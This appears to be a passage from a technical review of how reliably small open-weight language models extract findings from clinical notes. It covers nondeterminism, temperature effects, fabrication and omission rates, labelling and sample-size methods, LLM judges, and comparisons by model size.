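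They then repeated the test while the server was handling one to three other requests. Four of the twelve combinations now gave two or three different answers in twenty runs. Qwen3-4B's answers varied on the urgent-action prompt and Llama-3.1-8B's on the treatment prompt, whether or not the seed was fixed. Qwen3-4B's three answers recommended the same action but attributed it to different kinds of shock, so they differed in more than style. Each model always gave the same answer to the laboratory-value prompt. At higher temperature, one model gave a single answer to that prompt in all twenty runs and the other gave three different answers, while the two open-ended prompts produced 14 to 20 different answers.

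The main experiment tested placing orders rather than reading notes. It used MedAgentBench, in which a model acts as an agent in a simulated record system built from real, de-identified patient records. The model looks up data and writes requests, such as a referral or a magnesium prescription, and a fixed program scores the result. The team ran 50 tasks five times each at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. They left out zero because their machine had already given identical answers at that setting.

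| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order in some runs, none in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Average share of runs passed | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

Dropped orders became more common at a temperature of 0.7 in both models. They were also easy to overlook. In 26 Llama tasks, the agent placed an order in only some runs. It placed none in 72 runs of these tasks, and in 61 of those it declared the task finished. However, the correct action in some of these tasks was to order nothing, so the runs with an order may have been the mistaken ones.

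The number of tasks in which Llama's orders differed between runs rose from 11 at temperature 0.05 to 43 at 0.7, partly because it placed orders in many more tasks at 0.7. A fairer comparison uses the 20 tasks that had orders at both temperatures. In ten of them, the orders were consistent at 0.05 but inconsistent at 0.7, and none showed the reverse. At 0.7, Llama also changed clinical details between runs in 28 tasks. In one, it recorded the same blood pressure as "118/77" under the systolic code in one run, as 118 under the diastolic code in another, and as 77 under the diastolic code in a third.

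The pass rates show almost nothing of this inconsistency. Qwen's stayed at about 30% while the number of tasks with inconsistent orders rose from three to ten. But both agents were weak, and neither changed the substance of its orders on a task that it passed every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they showed that agents fail inconsistently, not that capable agents succeed inconsistently. For extraction, the most relevant result is the stable laboratory value, which came from one easy prompt about a number stated in the note. A question about penicillin allergy when the note doesn't mention it is much more likely to produce a near-tie.

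Quantisation was not a simple cause of the variation. It changes a model once and adds no randomness, and the four-bit models gave identical outputs every time when they ran alone. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Qwen3-4B at eight bits and temperature 0.7, the ten tasks that had produced inconsistent orders did so again. The number of tasks with orders sent to the wrong address fell from eight to none, but the number with dropped orders rose from four to twelve. The extra bits changed how the agent failed but did not make it more consistent. A clinic therefore needs to test the four-bit and eight-bit versions of a model separately. It is easy to switch versions by accident. In Ollama, the program the team used to run the models, leaving the quantisation suffix off a model's name downloads a different build.

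Hosted services are less repeatable because customers share the servers. In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) had twelve models write clinical notes from 112 transcripts of role-played consultations, ten times each at temperature zero. The open-weight models ran on Amazon's cloud. In the median case, 36% of the pairs of notes from the same transcript were identical for Llama 3.1 8B, and 62% were for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B gave identical notes every time, but the 1B model's notes were less similar to expert-written notes than those of any other model tested.

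### Whether zero temperature reduces errors

The most direct clinical evidence comes from *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, a validation study from September 2026. It tested automated extraction from medical reports at several temperatures and compared the results with a manual reference. The fields included organ, tumour stage and tumour size, with 485 to 2,067 values per field.

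| Temperature | Histology | T stage | N stage | Tumour size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | 95.5% | 92.4% | 78.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 95.5% | 91.3% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 78.3% |

Accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points on any field between temperatures of 0 and 0.5, and the changes had no consistent direction. Three runs at 0.1 also had almost identical accuracy. Tumour size was wrong in more than a fifth of reports at every setting, so randomness had little to do with why it was difficult. But stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable answers, because two runs can both get 78% of sizes right and be wrong about different patients.

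Some small models are more sensitive to temperature. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026) tested healthcare question answering and found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 lowered F1 in 52 of 84 configurations and raised it in 23. The median change was only −0.02, but for Mistral-7B it was −0.12. Each configuration ran once per temperature, so some of these differences may be chance. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models answered from a supplied text. Most models' scores for similarity to the reference answer changed by no more than 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1, but the older Falcon-7B's score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

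Very high temperatures are riskier. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested thirteen open-weight models on a hard general-knowledge exam. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy, and the other seven lost at most 10. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found no significant difference in recall between temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 knowledge questions. Its four models, which included Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B, are newer but too large for most clinics to run.

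*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest test of how temperature affects fabrication. It tested 35 open-weight models with 1 to 480 billion parameters at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and ran each configuration eight times. A program generated the non-clinical documents by filling templates with invented facts from a database, so the correct answers were known without human labelling. Some questions were about people or details missing from the documents, and any specific answer to these counted as fabricated. These questions resemble checklist items that a clinical note does not mention.

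Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. It gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42, and one of the three higher settings did so in the other 48. Roig concludes that the usual advice to choose zero can increase hallucination for most models. The count doesn't support that, because it compares zero with the best of three alternatives. If temperature made no difference, zero would have the lowest rate by chance in about a quarter of combinations, or 22 or 23 of 90, and it did so in almost twice as many. The figures don't identify a higher temperature that a clinic should prefer for avoiding fabrications.

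A model's overall accuracy rarely varied by more than 3 points between its best and worst temperatures, although Llama 3.2 3B's varied by almost 9. Lengthening the documents from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered the median model's accuracy by about 10 points. The choice of model mattered far more than temperature or document length. Even with the shortest documents and each model at its best temperature, fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% to 78%.

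### Answers that never end

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, can cause a model to repeat a phrase until it reaches the length limit. Each repetition can make the next one more probable, and greedy decoding never picks a less probable token that might break the loop. Neveditsin and colleagues saw small models do this on real hospital notes in their comparison of file formats.

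Roig counted the answers that reached the limit. With 32,000 tokens of documents, most models had almost none at any temperature. The table gives the percentage for three small models that had the problem, each at the document length where the study highlights it.

| Model and document length | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.1 | 10.6 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
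| Qwen3 4B (2507), 200,000 tokens | 13.3 | 12.4 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

A text of 128,000 tokens is close to 100,000 English words, so these figures apply more to whole charts than to single notes. Reasoning models have more chances to loop even on a short note, because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In its instructions for the original Qwen3 models, Alibaba advises against greedy decoding in reasoning mode because it can cause endless repetition. A clinic that uses such a model should start from the developer's recommended temperature and accept that answers will vary somewhat between runs.

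For other models, zero remains a sensible default if the software treats an answer that hits the limit as failed. The software can then retry that note at a temperature such as 0.4 and record the retry. Roig also suggests testing a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used. On a checklist, this could cause new errors because a correct answer may need to repeat "not documented" a dozen times.

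### One-sided errors and a narrower vocabulary

Greedy decoding can also change the direction of a model's errors. Suppose a model checks a hundred notes for a penicillin allergy and gives each one scores of 2.0 for "yes" and 1.9 for "no". Suppose also that "yes" is correct for about 52.5% of the notes, which matches the probability those scores imply. At temperature 1, the model would make about 50 errors, split evenly between false "yes" and false "no" answers. At temperature zero, it would make about 47, all of them false "yes" answers. Accuracy would improve slightly, but a registry built from the answers would list an allergy for all hundred patients instead of about half.

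It also becomes harder to catch wrong answers by repeating a question. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked small open-weight models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers agreed. Llama-3-8B-instruct's results on a general-knowledge exam were typical.

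| Temperature | Average accuracy | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62% | 43% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 49% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 58% | 22% |

Pinhanez and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised accuracy by 3 points but tripled the share of questions that the model consistently got wrong. When the model's repeated answers to a question agreed, they were right 86% of the time at temperature 1.0 and 73% at 0.3. The study did not test zero, but a model running alone at that setting gives the same answer every time, so repeated runs can help identify doubtful findings only at a higher temperature.

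When a model writes free text, always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) can favour stock phrases. Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to write chest X-ray reports from images and tested it on 2,000 real cases, using the clinicians' reports as the reference. With greedy decoding, 0.3% of the model's reports were distinct, or about six texts for 2,000 patients. The model's vocabulary was about 5% the size of the clinicians', and most of its reports were variations on a normal finding. Greedy decoding still scored higher than sampling on standard measures of text similarity, because most X-rays in such collections are normal.

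At a temperature of 0.7, 97% of the reports were distinct, but they were less similar to the clinicians' reports and contained new distortions. For example, at low non-zero temperature, the model's reports associated pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with male patients, which the clinicians' reports did not. The amount of repetition at temperature zero also depends on the model. With LLaVA-Rad, an existing model for radiology reports, 46% of the reports at that setting were distinct.

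Text written from an image is much harder to tie to its source than text copied from a note. If a note says "mastectomy", the model can copy the word, and greedy decoding may well be the best way to reproduce it. The risk of safe, generic answers is greater in fields where the model must choose its own words or a broad category, such as the main reason for admission. A clinic can check for such answers by comparing how often each value appears in the model's output and in a sample that people have labelled. If rare diagnoses are missing from the output and "other" is unusually common, the model is probably defaulting to them.

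### A repeat test for a clinic

A clinic can test repeatability without reference labels. It should use notes that resemble its real workload, including the longest ones and those densest with laboratory values. The notes should differ in length because outputs can vary at some input lengths but not others. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching did not change a model's scores on 512-token text at any batch size they tried, but changed them at more than half of the positions on 256-token text.

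The number of notes matters too. If one note in a hundred gives unstable answers, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

The first step is to run every note twice, one at a time, at temperature zero. The two sets of answers should be identical. If they aren't, the program may be applying a different temperature, or it may be reusing saved calculations from earlier prompts that begin with the same instructions, which LMSYS names as another source of variation. The second step is to run the notes as the clinic will, sending several requests at once and changing the order each time. Ten rounds are better than two because an alternative answer may appear only occasionally.

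Someone then compares the extracted values across runs, item by item. A "no" that becomes "not documented" matters more than a difference in spacing or in a free-text explanation. When a value changes, the model probably gave the two answers nearly equal probability, so a person should read that note. If many values change, the clinic can process notes one at a time, turn on a deterministic mode or reword the item.

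The clinic should keep these answers, together with the exact names and versions of the model file, the quantisation and the serving program. After changing any of these, the graphics driver or the card, it can run the same notes again and compare the new answers with the stored ones. Even an unchanged model can behave differently after an update. In Roig's tests at temperature zero, the very large DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 6.4% of the trap questions on one kind of hardware and 14.4% on another. Roig suspects that the serving software, whose versions were about two months apart, caused the difference, rather than the hardware. If an update changes more than a few answers, the clinic can no longer rely on its earlier error rates and has to measure them again on its labelled notes.

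## Measuring missed and invented findings

To measure a model's error rates, a clinic needs reference labels for a sample of its own notes. Labelling is most of the work. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a study of clinical researchers who extract data from charts, describes it as a major bottleneck. One participant checked prompts on five cases at a time, which is enough to catch a bad prompt but far too few cases to measure an error rate.

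### Making the reference labels

The sample should be drawn at random from the notes the model will process in routine use, excluding any used to write the prompt. A prompt adjusted until it works on twenty notes will look better on those twenty than on the next hundred. Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that a clinic could copy in *CONTEXT-PCa*, a protocol for a prostate cancer study in London. They will develop their prompt on 50 patients, freeze it, and then test it on at least 200 others. They plan to use a commercial model at temperature zero, but the procedure would work with any model.

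Two people with clinical training then label the notes independently, and they should do so before they see any of the model's answers. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, had two certified registry staff do this for the records of heart patients. The doctors who checked *MIMIC-Note-Extract* instead compared the model's entries with the source text. That is quicker, but a reader who starts from the model's list may overlook findings the model missed. A clinic that can't label every note twice can do so for part of the sample. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, two doctors reviewed 50 of the 171 cases for each section of the note, and one doctor reviewed the rest.

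Agreement between annotators is easy to overstate when a finding is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark an allergy in 2 of 100 notes, with only one note in common. They agree on 98 of the 100 notes, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.49. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* uses Gwet's AC1 instead, because raw agreement looks too high when nearly every extraction is correct. But AC1 is 0.98 in this example, so it would not reveal the problem either. The plain count is more informative, because it shows that both annotators marked the allergy in only one of the three notes where either did.

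The annotators then have to resolve their disagreements. In the heart study, they discussed each one until they agreed. Huang and colleagues will also send disputed items from 50 patients to a third reviewer, who sees neither the earlier labels nor the model's answer. They will sort the disputes by cause into ambiguous notes, annotators' mistakes and extraction errors. A better prompt can reduce extraction errors, but ambiguous notes will remain a problem for any extraction method.

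Items where both annotators agree with each other but not with the model are also worth rechecking, because people miss findings too. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025), several apparent model errors were omissions or wrong labels in the human reference. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians and a commercial model, GPT-5-mini, judge how fully hospital summaries covered 300 sentences from patients' records. The clinicians agreed with each other but not with the model in 58 cases, and a third annotator agreed with the model in 26 of them.

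Rereading only the disputed items tends to overstate the model's accuracy, because nobody rechecks findings that the model and both annotators missed. A clinic can estimate how often this happens by also rereading some undisputed items.

### Scoring each finding separately

Every item on the form needs its own precision and recall, since a pooled figure can hide an item that nearly always fails. Matheson and colleagues tested two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 3.5, on 4,214 registry answers for 25 real, de-identified patients. Pooled accuracy was 89.6%, but it fell to 84.0% when every question counted equally, because the easy questions applied to more patients.

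Among the 157 questions with at least 20 answers, accuracy ranged from 12% for the reason for the catheter laboratory visit to 100% for diabetes and hypertension. Accuracy was only 68% for a history of heart attack, which sounds as simple as diabetes. The figure for any one question is rough because there were so few patients. If a model answers 20 of 25 correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%.

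It helps to decide in advance how to handle items the model extracts poorly. If an item's F1 is below 0.80, Huang and colleagues will drop it, correct it by hand, or keep it and test how much it affects their results. A clinic that cares more about one type of error would do better to set separate limits for precision and recall.

### Precision and recall from the counts

Marchal, Janes and colleagues (2026) published their full error counts in *Clinical Term Extraction using Open-Source Small Language Models*, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. They tested 26 open-weight models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, all with deterministic decoding, on real discharge summaries of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The models had to report which of 85 labels each section of a summary mentioned. The labels included medications,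 breathing measurements and muscle test scores. Humans made the reference labels, but Marchal and colleagues don't say how many annotators there were or how well they agreed.

Checking 200 sections for 85 labels gave 17,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 789 were true findings and 16,211 were absences. The table compares two of the models with a set of regular expressions (hand-written search patterns).

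| | Correct | Invented | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 252 | 1,479 | 537 | 14.6% | 31.9% | 0.20 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 157 | 19 | 632 | 89.2% | 19.9% | 0.33 |
| Regular expressions | 429 | 229 | 360 | 65.2% | 54.4% | 0.59 |

For Llama-3-8B, precision is 252 / (252 + 1,479), or 14.6%, and recall is 252 / (252 + 537), or 31.9%. Someone checking its output would have to reject about six of every seven entries. Because the form is so long, Llama's specificity is still 90.9%. Hammer's output contains very few entries to reject, but it misses four-fifths of the findings.

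The method of averaging also affects the ranking. These F1 scores pool all the labels, so common ones dominate. Marchal and colleagues also calculated F1 for each label and averaged the results, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the best small model on the pooled score, drops from 0.378 to 0.295 on the per-label average, while Hammer rises from 0.325 to 0.356 and overtakes it.

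### Scoring 45.5% by returning nothing

Five of the 26 models never reported a label. Each had an exact-match score of 45.5%, which is the share of sections for which its complete list was correct. They got this score because 91 of the 200 sections contained no finding, so an empty list was correct for those.

Hammer had the highest exact-match score of any small model, at 46.0%, but this was just one section more than the models that found no true findings. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 found 261 true findings and scored lower than those models, at 44.0%. Scoring all 17,000 answers individually doesn't fix this, because an empty list gets 95.4% of them right, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gets 94.9% and Llama-3-8B gets 88.1%.

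Marchal and colleagues kept the empty sections to see whether models would invent findings there, and they warn readers to look at exact match alongside recall. The five models that returned no findings have zero recall, and their exact-match score is also zero on the 109 sections that contain findings. A clinic that uses exact match should therefore report it separately for notes with and without findings.

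The models recorded as finding nothing may have written answers that the software couldn't parse, since it stored an empty answer whenever parsing failed. A model whose answers were all badly formed would therefore also score 45.5%.

### What three patients can and cannot show

The 200 sections came from 23 discharge summaries for only three patients. One patient's summaries tend to repeat the same drugs and history, often in the same words, so a model that misses a drug once will probably miss it again. The 789 findings therefore contain much less information than 789 findings from different people would.

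A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of findings per patient (here 263) and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. If ρ were only 0.05, the divisor would be about 14, and the 789 findings would be equivalent to about 56 independent ones. The 95% margin around Llama-3-8B's recall would widen from about 3 percentage points to about 12. The actual ρ is unknown, and three patients are too few to estimate it.

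Marchal and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling note sections. This treats sections about the same patient as independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. Resampling whole patients would be better, but with only three patients there is little to resample.

The study can still support comparisons between models where the gap is very large. All the models read the same text, and testing on different patients seems very unlikely to erase a difference as large as 19 invented findings versus 1,479. The study can't establish what recall would be for ALS patients at another hospital. Marchal and colleagues present the results as evidence about error patterns rather than as a firm measure of accuracy.

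There is even less evidence for individual labels. Muscle test scores, medications, supplements and onset symptoms made up 84% of the true findings, while all the subscores of the main ALS rating scale together accounted for 26 findings. The test also checked only whether a term was present, so a model could get credit for detecting a lung capacity measurement without extracting the correct number.

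### How many notes to label

A clinic planning its own test needs enough notes to include sufficient true cases of each finding. Suppose a model finds all of n true cases. If its real miss rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound on the miss rate of about 3/n. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, a clinic needs about 60 true cases with no misses. For a finding present in 2% of notes, that takes about 3,000 notes.

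The shortcut is too rough for very small samples. For five cases without an error, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45%. The bound also rises quickly with misses. One miss in 60 cases raises it to 7.7%, and the clinic would need roughly 95 cases in total, still with only one miss, to bring it back below 5%.

Most models will miss more than one, so the clinic will usually want to estimate recall within a chosen margin. The usual formula is:

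n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected proportion and d is the margin. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* assumes 80% accuracy and a margin of 6 points, which gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0036, or 171 cases per section. Estimating recall with the same assumptions requires all 171 to be true cases.

| Finding present in | Notes for 60 true cases | Notes for 171 true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of notes | 300 | 855 |
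| 5% of notes | 1,200 | 3,420 |
| 2% of notes | 3,000 | 8,550 |

These numbers assume that each case comes from a different patient. Several notes per patient would push them up.

Measuring precision takes much less work than measuring recall, because a reviewer only has to check the findings the model reported. If 60 reported cases of a finding all prove correct, the share of invented ones is probably below 5%, and the reviewer has read at most 60 notes.

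When a finding is rare, reading a few hundred of the notes in which the model reported nothing can't rule out a high miss rate. Suppose the finding is present in 2% of notes, and someone reads 300 of these unflagged notes without discovering a miss. The upper bound on misses is then 1% of unflagged notes. Since only 2% of all notes have the finding, the model could still be missing about half the cases.

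Searching for keywords or diagnosis codes finds true cases faster than random sampling. However, the model probably handles notes that use the standard term best, so recall measured on them will be too high. Precision measured on such a sample doesn't apply to routine notes either, because precision depends on how common the finding is.

Each error rate needs a confidence interval, whatever the study design. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends these intervals because they show the possible size of an effect and the uncertainty around it. If a model finds 54 of 60 true cases, its recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 95%, so a clinic that needs at least 90% recall can't yet tell whether the model meets that requirement.

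### Using another language model as the judge

A clinic with thousands of notes may want a second language model to check the extracted findings. Researchers already use models this way in other areas of healthcare, but only six of the 49 studies covered by *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) concerned information extraction. In 13 studies compared in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the checking models agreed with human experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

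An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge errs by missing findings or by inventing them. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a judge to decide whether generated texts stated that a patient had a particular diagnosis. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 85% of 300 texts and missed no positive case. But 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, so a registry that relied on it would overcount diagnoses by more than half.

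Matching totals can be just as misleading. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a paper on timelines built from mental health records, compares a judge with human reviewers on 52 notes. The reviewers counted 608 timing errors and the judge counted 602. But the judge missed 169 of the 175 time labels that the reviewers had found too specific. Its total came close largely because it counted 200 errors that the reviewers had not marked.

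The most direct test of how judges handle omissions is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), by the team that audited commercial AI scribes. The researchers took consultation transcripts from public collections and wrote others themselves. They listed the facts in each transcript and used the list to prepare a clean note. They then made 500 copies, each with one known error. Of the 495 copies they used to test the main judges, 293 were missing a fact and 202 had a fact added or altered.

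The judge was a commercial GPT model that read the transcript and the note. Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, combining three choices. The prompt asked only whether the note's contents were correct, or also whether anything important was missing. The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10, and did so either once or eight times.

They first compared the judge's verdict on each flawed note with its verdict on the clean version. Guessing would rank the flawed note lower half the time. When a fact was added or altered, the eight judge designs ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, the designs did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs. Two of the designs showed the same gap when rerun with a Gemini model.

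In real use, a judge has no clean version of a note to compare with. On single notes, the best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones. If a fifth of a clinic's outputs had an omission, this design would flag 6.9% of all outputs, compared with 6.5% if none did, and that difference is too small to tell the two cases apart. The yes-or-no designs that asked about missing information flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean ones.

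Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the judge can compare an invented fact with the transcript, whereas an omission leaves no text to compare. Rewording the prompt, changing the answer format and taking more votes made little practical difference, and automated prompt optimisation did no better. One optimised prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 new ones. A clinic that tunes and tests its prompt on the same notes may likewise overestimate how well it will work on new ones.

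### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had the model first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether the note contained each one. One version used separate calls and flagged a note if any fact graded as critical was absent. The other did everything in a single long prompt, with room for the model to reason before answering.

| | Separate calls | Single prompt |
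|---|---|---|
| Notes with any omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |

Even the better version missed almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both versions did very badly when the note restated the missing fact in another section, but this matters less for extraction, where a finding only has to appear in the list once.

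Averaging the individual checks lost much of their benefit. On a smaller test set, clean notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed notes 92.9%. The gap was small because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

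The single prompt's cut-off, which flagged any note scoring below 10, also failed on real scribe notes. Among the commercial notes in which a review panel had found no error, only 55.8% scored 10, compared with at least 90% of the clean benchmark notes. A clinic would have to set its own cut-off using notes that people have already checked.

People don't seem to share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as other planted errors. But the doctors caught only a quarter to a third of either kind, which is a good reason to have annotators label findings from the note instead of correcting the model's list.

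A fixed checklist supplies the questions that the successful judges had to write. A judge that answers each item from the note is performing a second extraction. A clinic can use disagreements between the two sets of answers to choose which notes to read, but they won't reveal findings that both models miss, so they can't replace a measured miss rate.

With an open list or a summary, the judge also has to decide which missing facts matter. Lin and colleagues' system, published in November 2026, uses a small encoder trained on real hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would cover in the discharge summary. For a new patient, the encoder selects the 100 most important sentences, and a language model checks whether the generated summary covers each one. The uncovered sentences become candidate omissions.

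Gemini-2.5-pro, a commercial model, wrote the summaries. Each system produced ten candidates per summary, and the comparison system used GPT-5-mini to rate the importance of every sentence. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the results for 25 admissions without knowing which system had produced each candidate.

| Candidates confirmed as important omissions, per summary | OmitEHR | Language model alone |
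|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR was clearly better at choosing what to show a reviewer, and it cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary. But the clinicians often disagreed about which omissions were important. Lin and colleagues also didn't test the reviewers with sentences that were already covered or unimportant, so it is unknown how often they would have confirmed a false candidate.

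The review measured precision but not recall. To find the omissions that the system overlooked, the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission, which was not feasible. A clinic can therefore use OmitEHR to get real examples of missing findings, but not to estimate the share of findings that a model misses. OmitEHR's coverage check, like Fox and colleagues' judges, ran on commercial models, so a clinic that keeps its notes on site would first have to test a local model for the check.

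### Reporting the settings and the labels

Another clinic can interpret an error rate only if it knows how the researchers ran the model and who made the labels. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist that covers both. Researchers who follow it report the model's version and decoding settings such as the temperature, random seed and maximum output length. They also report the written labelling instructions, the annotators' background, the share of the data that more than one person labelled, and how well the annotators agreed.

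Many studies leave out basic details about how they ran the model. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between November 2022 and December 2024. Only 16.7% mentioned temperature or a similar setting, and 27.6% gave the exact model version. The share that printed their full prompts fell from 51.6% before the TRIPOD-LLM reporting checklist first appeared online in July 2024 to 30.3% afterwards. Many of the later studies were probably under way before the checklist came out, so the drop is not yet evidence that researchers ignored it.

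## Choosing between models, and between models and older methods

A clinic with labelled notes can test any method on them, but it can't try every model available for download. Published comparisons help it choose which ones to test. Several also suggest that, for some findings, an older method will do better than a small language model with a prompt.

### Model size

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,060 real pathology and radiology reports from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. The reports covered six use cases, including melanoma, liver tumours and neurodegenerative disease, and domain experts labelled them by hand. The models ran at their developers' recommended settings rather than all at temperature zero. The table gives the average score per group,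 using each model's best prompting method. A perfect score is 1.

| Group in the study | Models | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Large (over 150 billion parameters) | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B | 0.78 |
| Medium (40–150 billion) | Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5 72B, Nemotron Super 49B | 0.77 |
| Small (4–40 billion) | Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, DeepSeek R1 Qwen3 8B | 0.77 |
| Tiny (up to 4 billion) | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 1.7B, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 0.57 |
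| Medical (27–70 billion) | Med42 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B, MedGemma 27B | 0.73 |

The small models did about as well as the large ones, but two of the three small models have 24 and 27 billion parameters. At 4 bits, those two need roughly 14 to 16 GB of memory before any text is loaded. Gemma 3 4B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, is in the group that scored 0.57. The only model between these sizes has 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show where performance starts to drop.

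In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) tested many more models in that gap. They ran 46 models, 42 of them open-weight, at temperature zero on 380 real notes from two American hospitals. They used a separate prompt for each of 29 conditions to ask whether the patient had it. A medical student labelled one hospital's notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the other's.

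| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.5% | 20.1% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.0% | 42.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 54.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.9% | 73.0% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.8% | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o (commercial) | 64.4% | 78.5% | 70.7% |

F1 rises steeply with model size up to 7 or 8 billion parameters and slowly after that. Almost all of the gain is in precision. In the researchers' statistical model, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the odds that a reported condition was correct by about 3.6, but multiplied the odds of detecting a condition that was present by only 1.06. Some of the smallest models answered "yes" too often. Qwen 1.5 0.5B had 100% recall and 15.1% precision, the same as answering "yes" to every question, since 15.1% of the reference labels were positive.

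*A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian comparison on real hospital notes, found the same weakness in Llama 3.2 3B. Measured against an existing chart review, the model had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of only 0.4. Phi 4, with 14 billion parameters, had a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.77.

Models of similar size can make very different errors. At the rates in the table, Llama 3.1 8B would miss about 400 of the 1,666 true conditions in the American notes and report about 1,060 false ones. Qwen 2.5 7B would miss about 650 and report about 375 false ones. Their F1 scores are only 3 points apart. If staff will check every reported finding, Llama may be the better choice, because a reviewer can delete a false entry but won't see a missing one. If nobody checks the findings, Qwen would leave far fewer false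 entries in the table.

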